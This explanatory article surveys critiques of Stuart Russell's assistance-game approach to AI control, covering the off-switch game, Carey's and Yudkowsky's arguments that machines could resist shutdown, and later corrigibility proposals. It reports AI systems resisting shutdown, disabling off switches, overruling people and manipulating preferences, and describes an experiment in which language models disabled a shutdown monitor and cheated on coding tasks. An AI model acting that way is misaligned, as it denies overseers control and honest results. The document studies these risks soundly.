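# Criticisms of Stuart Russell's assistance-game approach and Russell's replies

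## What is an assistance game, and why would it make a machine accept being switched off?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together. The machine's only aim is to give the person what they want, but only the person knows what that is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes it as a foundation for AI systems that stay under human control however capable they become. He and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) have developed the idea since 2016. Their best-known result is that, under certain assumptions, a machine playing such a game does better by letting a person switch it off than by preventing this. Critics mostly dispute those assumptions or doubt that anyone could build the machine.

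### The trouble with a fixed objective

Russell starts by criticising how AI researchers define success. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" in which designers write down an objective, such as a cost to minimise or a reward to collect, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works for chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but it works badly when people have to spell out what they want, because they leave things out. For example, if a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again.

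This hardly matters with a weak machine, since someone can switch it off and correct the objective. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues that this remedy fails as machines become more capable. A machine that is off achieves nothing, so almost any fixed objective gives a good enough planner a reason to stay on. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This requires only a goal and the ability to work out what would get in its way, not a survival instinct.

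Russell doesn't think it is enough to forbid a machine to disable its off switch. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested roughly that, with the goal "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch". Russell replies that a machine could obey to the letter and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. Legislators have tried for thousands of years to write tax law without loopholes, and people with a reason to find loopholes keep finding them. It works better to have people who want to pay their taxes, and Russell looks for the equivalent in machines.

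### Three principles

*Human Compatible* sets out the alternative in three principles, meant as guidance for researchers rather than as laws for a machine to consult:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

"Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. Under the first principle, the machine's own survival has no value except as a means of being useful. Russell counts commands, requests, permissions and inaction as behaviour, along with the artefacts and social structures that people have made. Nobody has to choose a set of values to install, since the machine is supposed to learn each person's preferences separately.

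The second principle matters most, but uncertainty affects the machine's behaviour only if it can still learn more about what it should be maximising. A machine that can't learn more can replace the range of possibilities with their average and behave exactly like a machine with a fixed objective. Russell's model differs because the machine keeps receiving information from people about their preferences while it runs.

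### The game in symbols

The first formal version came from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Russell co-wrote. A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has two players, a human H and a machine R (for "robot"), and these ingredients:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the machine;
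- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function, which gives one number per step, and that number is the payoff of both players;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which supply the machine's prior, meaning its beliefs about θ before it has any evidence;
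- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with an initial state s₀ and reward parameters θ drawn from the distribution P₀, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose actions, and then see what the other did. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of the human's rewards. Because the machine cannot observe those rewards directly, it has to infer θ from the human's actions, updating its prior after each one.

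Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's current belief about θ. This turns the two-player problem into a planning problem for a single agent with hidden information (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). Such problems are still hard, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human has full information. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls CIRL the base case of assistance games. The wider family also includes games with several people, and with people who act irrationally or do not know their own preferences.

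### Why this differs from watching and imitating

The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a technique Russell helped to found in the late 1990s. An IRL algorithm watches someone act and works out which reward function would make that behaviour optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a machine simply maximise that reward function. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could come to want coffee itself, when it should learn that the person wants coffee. This is easy to fix by tying the preference to the person.

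The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that a machine is learning from them has a reason to teach it. A surgeon with a student in the room, for example, points out mistakes to avoid and explains what to do if something goes wrong, which would make no sense if the surgeon were operating alone.

A toy example from the paper illustrates this. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the machine then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Working alone, someone with θ = 0.49, who slightly prefers staples, would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the machine would infer a real preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each, the machine would make 50 of each, worth 50, so giving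 up 0.02 at the first step gains 4.1 at the second. At the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. An ordinary IRL algorithm would infer exact indifference from the same choice.

The same effect appeared in a simulated navigation task. A person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible. In one example of the second kind, the demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid.

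### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, the machine can learn from a human's decision to switch it off, as it can from other human behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to a single decision. The machine is considering an action with value U to the human, and only the human knows U. The machine can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or defer, by proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it (payoff U) or switches the machine off (payoff 0).

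In the version in *Human Compatible*, Robbie the robot is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. Robbie believes the booking's value to her is uniformly distributed between −40 and +60, so booking at once has an expected value of +10. Switching itself off is worth 0. If Robbie defers to Harriet, there is a 40 percent chance that the value is negative, in which case she says no and the result is 0. There is a 60 percent chance that it is positive, in which case she says yes and the average value is 30. Deferring is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is more than the 10 expected from booking at once.

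The extra 8 points come from Harriet preventing bad bookings, which have a 40 percent chance of occurring and an average loss of 20. This gain depends on her answer reflecting her interests. If a faulty circuit instead cut Robbie's power 40 percent of the time, whatever the hotel was worth, waiting would yield only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Robbie would do better to book at once. A machine that models the person at the switch as a random hazard therefore has no reason to protect the switch.

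The general theorem covers any belief about U, provided that the human is rational, which here means allowing the action exactly when U is at least 0. Write Δ for the expected value of deferring minus that of the machine's best alternative. Then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) } ≥ 0.

The first term is what deferring gains over switching off, and the second is what it gains over acting at once. In the hotel case they are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8. Neither term can be negative, so deferring is never worse than either alternative. If the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both terms are positive and deferring is strictly better.

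In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues had looked for ways to make a machine corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown and has no incentive to prevent either. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could get was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Robbie, by contrast, has a positive reason to leave the switch with Harriet. In a later version of the problem, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal about their preferences before the machine decides. If the human is fully rational, the machine again never disables the switch.

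The theorem builds on an older result about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility should never turn down free information before making a decision, because the old choice is still available and the information matters only if it reveals a better one. Harriet's yes or no is information about whether U is positive. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that the two results match only while the signal is accurate. If Robbie might mishear the answer, learning it can be worthwhile even when deferring to it is not.

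Robbie still has an incentive to defer when it is fairly confident, but the incentive becomes small. In Neth's variant of the example, Robbie's belief about the hotel's value to Harriet ranges from −10 to +90, so Robbie is 90 percent sure that she will like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

### What the proof assumes

Russell expects the link between uncertainty and deference to hold in more realistic versions of the game. The proof covers a narrow case, and critics have objected to each of its assumptions.

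- The prior is correct. In the model, the machine's belief about U is the very distribution from which chance draws U. Strictly, the incentive needs less than this, only some doubt about whether the action is good or bad. But designers have to supply that doubt, and misspecification, an error in what they build in, can remove it. If Robbie's prior ran from 0 to 60, booking and deferring would both be worth 30, and Robbie would have no reason to ask even if Harriet loathed the hotel. The researcher Ryan Carey later built counterexamples on errors of this kind. Nor can designers play safe by making the machine as doubtful as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.
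- The human is rational and knows what the action is worth. A Harriet who sometimes gives the wrong answer weakens the incentive. If the machine is already certain of U, deferring is optimal only when she makes no mistakes at all.
- Feedback is free. In Neth's variant, a cost of one point for interrupting Harriet would bring the value of deferring down to 39.5, below the 40 for booking at once.
- There is one round, and Harriet's decision is the only source of information. Over many rounds, each answer reduces the doubt on which the incentive depends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a machine with another way of finding out might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act.
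- There is one person. The paper suggests that H could stand for the whole human race, but a single U leaves no room for people who disagree.

Neth adds the assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that gives any probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in some situations. A machine designed to give special weight to the worst case may also refuse it. All of this assumes that the machine follows a decision rule, and Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to one.

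## Does the machine still accept shutdown if its model is wrong, or once it has learned enough?

Under the off-switch theorem, a machine has a reason to defer only while it is unsure whether its action is good and expects the human's answer to help it find out. Ryan Carey argues that a programming error can remove this reason before the machine has learned anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that learning eventually removes it, and that a capable machine would foresee this and resist shutdown early.

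### A sign error

People want an off switch in case everything else fails, including the code that represents what they want. So *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption that the programmers wrote the reward function correctly.

In Carey's simplest game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human tells the machine what to do, and the machine decides whether to comply. In 90 percent of cases the programmers have entered the formula correctly. In the other 10 percent they have typed a plus instead of the minus, so the machine values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human says. Its model allows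 for occasional human error, so it treats an order to take the safe action as a mistake.

The disaster happens only when the sign error and θ = 1 occur together, which has a 5 percent chance, so the loss of 50 contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even with perfect instructions in every other case, the game's expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05, so the human would do better not to use the machine.

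Adding a shutdown option changes nothing if the machine decides whether to take it, because it compares a payoff of 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for going ahead. Hard-coding the response so that a shutdown order always works does help. The human can then ask for the safe action every time and order a shutdown if the machine disobeys. The payoff is 1 in 90 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

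That works until the machine finds a way around the point where the human can reach the button. The faulty machine takes the detour, because it thinks the human might press the button by mistake, and the expected loss of 2.5 returns. Carey tries two repairs:

- Pay the machine a large reward for shutting down. A machine with the correct formula then shuts down as well, and the game is worth 0.
- Pay it exactly what it would have expected to earn by carrying on, an older idea called utility indifference. If the detour costs the machine 0.01, it accepts shutdown. If the detour earns it 0.01, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to another use, it avoids the button.

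Carey chose these probabilities and payoffs, so they aren't evidence of how often such errors occur. With a 5 percent chance of a sign error instead of 10, the first game would be worth about +0.23, but the faulty machine would ignore orders whatever the chance of such an error. The theorem assumes correct beliefs, so it doesn't cover this machine, and no amount of evidence will move the machine towards the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a similar warning in the original paper, writing that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct".

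Russell and colleagues proposed a safeguard against bad models in 2017. The machine obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it obeys from then on. Carey replies that the check relies on the same faulty model. If the machine can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label, it will predict the human's choices perfectly, pass its own test, and then perform the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, it will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

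Carey's remedy is a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The machine should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey doesn't supply a design, but thinks it "quite feasible" to describe one within the CIRL framework. So the paper objects to relying on uncertainty alone for shutdown, and leaves open whether an assistance game could include another safeguard.

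### Fully updated deference

Carey's machine misbehaves because of a bug. Yudkowsky's argument, in *Problem of fully updated deference* on the explanatory website Arbital, also covers a machine that runs exactly as designed, if the design doesn't lead it to what people really want. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Carey's research.

Suppose a machine gives equal probability to three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and no single outcome does well on all three. It believes that people know which one is right and will pursue it fairly well if left alone. The machine starts to optimise U₁ and sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50 percent each. It could carry on regardless, bet everything on U₂ or on U₃, aim for a compromise, or shut down. Shutting down beats the compromise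 whenever

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃),

where c is the best compromise the machine can find, and h₂ and h₃ are what people would achieve by themselves if U₂ or U₃ were right. People can be much worse than the machine at getting what they want and still win this comparison, because they would be aiming at the right target. The wider the range of possibilities, the larger their advantage.

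Yudkowsky objects that the machine could instead avoid shutdown, learn as much as it can about which function is right, and then optimise that function. Suppose the compromise would score 0.5 on average, and people left alone would score 0.6. With only these choices, the machine shuts down. But if it expects to score 0.95 after learning, it will prefer to stay on.

If the machine learns correctly, people benefit when it resists shutdown, because they get 0.95 instead of 0.6 and were wrong to try to switch it off. But the machine calculates the 0.95 using whatever utility function its learning rule leads to. Suppose that function is T, and the outcome that scores 0.95 on T is worth 0 to people. The machine's calculation is the same, so it resists shutdown when people need to switch it off.

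A machine that can predict what it will eventually believe has a reason to protect itself even while it is still learning and uncertain. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine of this kind would be about as corrigible as one given T as a fixed objective from the start.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the machine believe it can't find out which function is right. But the machine defers only because it thinks people's behaviour depends on which function is right, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If people behaved the same way whichever function was right, and did reasonably well on all of them, the machine could probably find something that did better on all of them. And if it believed that nothing people do is evidence about which function is right, it would learn nothing from their reaching for the switch either.

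Giving the machine a better learning rule later doesn't work either, since it has the same incentive to resist a change to its learning rule as a change to its objective. People would want the machine to take their attempt to switch it off as a sign that its conclusions will be wrong however much it learns. The problem, according to Yudkowsky, is that the machine can update on any evidence it understands, and will then trust its updated conclusion. He knows of no ordinary way to make it keep doubting its own reasoning.

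### Russell's replies

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explained this argument to a general audience and published Russell's objections with Yudkowsky's answers. Apart from a disagreement about deep learning, the exchange is about what the machine would learn and what it would do while it was still learning.

Alexander suggested that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because designers still have to write down correct rules for inferring human preferences, even though they no longer have to write down the preferences correctly. Russell replies that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing an algorithm for square roots and proving that it works doesn't evade the problem. He says that by Alexander's standard, computer science would never have made any progress.

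Yudkowsky grants much of this. A rule that could learn all human preferences is almost certainly far simpler than the preferences themselves, so looking for one is progress towards a machine that nobody would need to correct. But he denies that it is progress towards a machine that accepts shutdown. If the rule learns the wrong utility function, the machine pursues that function, even though the rule was meant to learn what people want. The square-root analogy also assumes that someone has proved the algorithm correct, and no one has such a proof for a rule that infers preferences.

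Russell next objects that MIRI has misdescribed the machine. He says the machine starts from a weak prior, which commits it to very little, and its beliefs converge gradually. While it can still learn more, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero, for example by telling it that people want the universe filled with paperclips and leaving only the colour uncertain.

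Yudkowsky replies that the machine can resist shutdown without being certain what humans want. It stops investigating when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking. From then on it maximises the average of the objectives it still considers possible. It can also foresee that it will stop investigating, and defend itself against shutdown beforehand. This follows from Russell's own point that uncertainty matters only while the machine can still learn.

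Russell then applies the off-switch game to the option of staying on to learn, treating "do nothing, keep observing" as the proposed action. If this might do harm, for example because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the machine has a reason to ask first. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem.

Russell does not directly answer this point in the exchange. His reply seems right about observation alone, but Yudkowsky's option also includes what the machine does afterwards. Quietly watching people for a year is harmless only if they can still switch the machine off at the end. The original paper warns that a machine might disable its off switch while it learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this warning that deference depends on what other sources of information the machine has, as well as on how well calibrated its uncertainty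 is.

Russell's last reply is that the prior can exclude the true utility function as long as it includes one that is close enough. Suppose it includes one that is 0.1 percent different, meaning that if the machine maximises that function, people still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had. That is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the arithmetic. MIRI worries that any rule anyone can currently state would lead the machine to values far from human ones, and that maximising those values would destroy everything people care about. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that refuses correction, so its designers couldn't add a line of code they had left out.

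### Can the machine end up wrong for good?

Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky's argument succeeds if the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct, and that Russell's replies succeed otherwise. Carey's sign error produces such a model in a small example. Whether a realistic learning system would have one is an empirical question, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offers evidence on how likely it is.

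Russell's near-miss reply is weaker than it appears because he defines the difference between two utility functions by its result. Two functions can agree about almost every situation people have been in and still disagree completely about the unusual one a powerful machine would create. The machine would need to be nearly right about that situation, where it has the least evidence.

A machine with a wrong model won't necessarily resist shutdown. Arbital lists exceptions, such as a machine whose best outcome happens to coincide with people's, or one that would lose more by fighting than it would gain. Responding to arguments for shutdown resistance more broadly, Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that staying on may serve one of a machine's goals without serving all of them together, and that many goals would suffer badly in a catastrophe. A machine that had learned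 to give human welfare some weight might therefore accept shutdown in the cases that matter most. Thorstad asks for assumptions about the machine's goals and how it weighs them, and the phrase "far from human values" specifies neither.

One defence of assistance games is that fully updated deference is a case of a bad prior rather than a separate problem, since the true utility function isn't among the three candidates in Yudkowsky's example. If it were, a machine that resisted shutdown would either be right that shutdown would be bad for people or have made a mistake, and a more capable machine should make fewer mistakes. A prior that includes the true function is easy to describe in the abstract, for example as one that gives some probability to every possible computer program, but reasoning with it could be intractable. The defence also relies on the machine interpreting its evidence properly.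 The assumptions that connect people's behaviour to their preferences are part of the design, and if they are bad, a machine can apply them without making any error that greater intelligence would reveal.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the root problem is how to learn values, but thinks this is why the argument about fully updated deference matters. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write a procedure that gets human values right, even with unlimited data, and they wanted corrigibility so that they wouldn't need one. The argument shows that uncertainty about preferences doesn't remove that need, because such uncertainty produces good behaviour in the long run only if the learning procedure is good.

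Christiano is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about what happens before then. He thinks realistic uncertainty about human wishes is very unlikely to lead a machine to kill everyone, because people so obviously oppose this. He also thinks a machine might learn that people want it to be corrigible.

Christiano also reports a more modest hope that Russell expressed in conversation. Inferring what people want may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that at each stage researchers have a prior good enough for the machines of the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. Researchers would have to replace each machine's prior as the science improved, and by Yudkowsky's argument a capable machine would resist that. So Russell's hope seems to require either that each prior is already good enough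 for the machine to accept a new one, or that something other than uncertainty keeps the machine open to change.

### Building deference in separately

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving the machine five separate utility functions, in order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do the task. The first is +1 if the machine waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. The machine maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh breaking a safety rule. Deferring scores highest whatever the machine believes about human preferences, so learning more about them gives it no reason to stop deferring.

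Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game where neither player sees everything, a machine following any optimal strategy waits for the human, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth, even if the human makes mistakes. A second theorem covers many rounds and machines that create other machines. If the learned utility functions and the machine's planning are each only slightly off, the chance of a safety violation has an upper limit that rises in proportion to the errors.

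The value of a machine that always waits for a person's decision depends on that person's judgment, and Nayebi shows that a corrigible machine can still leave people worse off. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human switches the machine off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. Over many rounds, the guarantee has content only if the machine's expected usefulness in its worst round is at least the maximum possible in any round, a condition that real tasks would almost never satisfy.

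Carey's objection still partly applies to this design, because the theorems hold only when errors are small, and a reversed sign in the deference term would be a large one. But programmers can check one short rule about waiting much more easily than a complete prior over human preferences, so Nayebi's proposal resembles Carey's verified module. If attackers rewrite the machine, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, though its behavior can still be checked over a limited number of steps. Nayebi says the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models, since developers would still have to train the five functions accurately.

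*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also solves the shutdown problem by giving one consideration absolute priority over others, while keeping the machine unsure what people want.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead starts with almost any goal and alters it so that the machine accepts changes to it, including shutdown. Hudson, who did much of the work while visiting CHAI, points out that the off-switch result presupposes a machine already trying to satisfy a human's preferences, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The transformation first gives the machine a free way to refuse any update, so that it has no reason to pay for another way. It then rewards each action as follows:

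reward for action a = Q(a, refusing updates) + δ if the machine accepts updates.

Q is the total reward the machine would expect under its original goal if it took action a and refused updates, and δ is a small bonus. The machine collects this reward when it chooses the action, and it ignores any later rewards. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, past a point where people may shut it down, or first make a detour to disable the shutdown signal. With invented values, going straight and refusing shutdown is worth 10, the detour 9, and going straight and accepting shutdown 5. After the transformation, going straight and accepting shutdown is worth 10 + δ, more than any other option.

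Hudson proves that this works without any loss of performance before an update request arrives. This is notable because Thorstad argues that technical fixes for the shutdown problem tend to greatly reduce performance. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that an action has the same effects whatever goal the machine holds. Disrupting the update channel must also leave the machine at least slightly worse off. In Carey's last game, avoiding the button earned 0.01, so the transformed machine would still avoid it. Hudson acknowledges that a machine may block shutdown as a side effect of pursuing something else.

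Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and the instructions warned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1 percent. They still cheated in about 92 percent of cases, because the transformation makes a model accept correction without improving the goal it pursues in the meantime. Hudson has not yet tested whether training on the transformed goal would work better than describing it in a prompt.

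## What if people are irrational, changeable and many?

In the simplest assistance game, the human is one person with fixed preferences who acts sensibly on them. Real people make mistakes, change their minds and disagree with each other. Russell discusses all of this in *Human Compatible*, mostly as research still to be done, and researchers at CHAI and elsewhere have since worked on much of it.

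### How many mistakes will the machine tolerate?

Neth considers what happens if Harriet sometimes gives Robbie, the hotel-booking robot, the wrong answer. When Robbie is 90 percent sure that she will like the hotel, booking without asking has an expected value of 40 points. Deferring to her is worth 40.5 points if she never errs, but only about 39.7 if she errs 2 percent of the time. Deferring is better only if her error rate is below about 1.2 percent.

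The same calculation gives a general rule, using the two terms from the off-switch theorem: G, the average gain from a good action times the probability that it is good, and L, the average loss from a bad one times the probability that it is bad. If Harriet errs at a rate ε, deferring secures G except when she wrongly refuses, and costs L only when she wrongly agrees:

value of deferring = (1 − ε)G − εL.

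Acting at once is worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring beats both only while

ε < min(G, L) / (G + L).

In Russell's original example, G is 18 and L is 8, so Robbie tolerates an error rate of up to 8/26, or about 31 percent. In Neth's, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. As Robbie grows more confident that an action is good, L shrinks, and so does the error rate it will accept. Unless Harriet is perfectly reliable, Robbie will stop asking her once it is confident enough. The rule assumes that she errs equally often whatever is at stake. If she errs mostly over hotels she hardly cares about, her mistakes do less harm and Robbie will tolerate more of them.

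Neth doubts that designers can remove the problem. Better microphones would stop Robbie mishearing Harriet, but people also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. Designers could build Robbie to assume that she never errs, but a machine with such a naive model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### Should a machine overrule people?

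Perhaps a machine should sometimes ignore a mistaken human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a self-driving car that should not hand over control because a child has pressed the wrong button. The paper studies a robot that receives an order in each round and decides whether to follow it. It proves that the best possible robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational, and otherwise does better by sometimes disobeying. The worse the human's orders, the more the robot eventually gains from its independence, although it also learns more slowly from them. In the long run, it follows an order only when that order is the best one available.

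The case for letting a robot sometimes disobey assumes that it has a correct model of the human. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors leaned towards obedience and still did better than the purely obedient ones. The researchers therefore recommend richer models, and robots that err on the side of obedience for now. They also found that the theoretically best robot is fragile, because it has to know how error-prone the human is. A simpler robot, which picks whichever preferences best explain the orders so far, makes the same choices even if its estimate of the human's error rate is wrong.

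Neth grants that Robbie may be right to ignore Harriet if its prior is reasonable. But a good prior over objectives is presumably as hard to write down as the right objective. Once Harriet can err, the details of the prior determine whether she can switch Robbie off. Neth applies this to one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine confident enough in the plan would go ahead without asking. Neth doesn't estimate how often this would happen, but points out that one such decision could be irreversible.

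### Working out what people meant

Russell proposes that machines model human error. In *Human Compatible*, he notes that the Go champion Lee Sedol played moves that guaranteed his defeat by the program AlphaGo, and says it would be silly to conclude that Lee wanted to lose. A machine that models how people make mistakes can infer what they were trying to do.

Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour is a large research programme. In a summary of Russell's book, Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, lists some of the difficulties. Most of what people do is a small part of some larger plan, so a single action is little evidence of what they want overall. Many options never occur to them, so failing to choose one is weak evidence that they don't want it. A person's memory of an experience may also conflict with how it felt at the time. Russell wants AI researchers to work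 with psychologists and neuroscientists on how preferences produce behaviour. Shah thinks it would be extremely hard to get a model of this completely right. He finds it plausible that a machine uncertain about people's preferences would let them correct its mistakes as they came up, but he isn't sure this would be enough.

According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, if the human makes mistakes, the machine stays under supervision only if it keeps track of how unsure it is about what the human wants, rather than relying on a single best guess.

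A machine can also misread someone who makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot and a person building one of two shapes from blocks. For the first shape, the only sensible next move is to put a block at the side. For the second, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. If the robot assumes that people act as if they were alone, and initially gives the first shape a probability b below one third, then seeing the person put a block at the side raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). This is still less than one half, so the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does.

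A robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal can avoid this, because someone who wanted the second shape could have put a block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one move is enough in games where the human has a suitable signal for each goal. Reading behaviour as teaching, which was part of the original CIRL proposal, can therefore make a machine easier to correct as well as more helpful.

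### Many rounds and costly questions

The off-switch game ends after one decision. If it continues, even a perfectly reliable Harriet may be unable to switch Robbie off. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 to her and the other +1. Robbie proposes the first, and she tells it to switch off. It now knows the first action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to ask about the second, so it does better to sit idle for a round than to shut down.

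Giving Harriet a third answer, "wait", solves this. If she could have said "wait" but switched Robbie off instead, Robbie can infer that it has nothing useful left to offer.

That inference depends on her judging well, and a plan that runs over many rounds is hard to judge. She would make fewer mistakes if Robbie asked about one small step at a time, but answering takes time and effort. A household robot that asked before opening every drawer would be useless. A machine that takes her time and effort into account will sometimes act without asking. It may still shut down when told to, which could be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, but the original theorem doesn't guarantee this.

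### Making people easier to please

In the formal game, what the human wants is fixed at the start. If a machine can change what people want, it can score well by making them easier to satisfy. Russell's main example in *Human Compatible* is social media. An algorithm that maximises clicks does better when users are more predictable, and people with extreme political views are more predictable, so it pushes users towards extremes. Neth notes that this problem would remain even if machines always let people switch them off.

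*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, gives each state of mind its own reward function. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later showing at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

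Going by Bob's original preferences would prevent this but can fail in other cases. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist to begin with, the system would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A machine that followed that ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he became.

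They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and find a flaw in each:

| What the machine goes by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It changes people early to win easy approval later |
| Preferences at the end | It can manipulate freely, because earlier objections count for nothing |
| Preferences at the start | It holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
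| Preferences people would have had without the machine | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and may still manipulate them |
| Preferences at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often it can do almost nothing |
| Preferences about the next step only | It offers clickbait, and is less capable |
| One "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set, and the machine may still push people away from it |
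| Act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction | Often it can do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. This is a difficulty for assistance games, which rely on the machine to learn what people want. In their examples, the machine already knows every reward function and how each one changes, so further learning would not help.

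*Human Compatible* suggests that machines might learn how people want their preferences to change. For example, a person might be happy to be persuaded by good arguments but not by flattery. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly express such wishes, and they think adding a way to do so could be useful. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

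### What if there is no utility function to learn?

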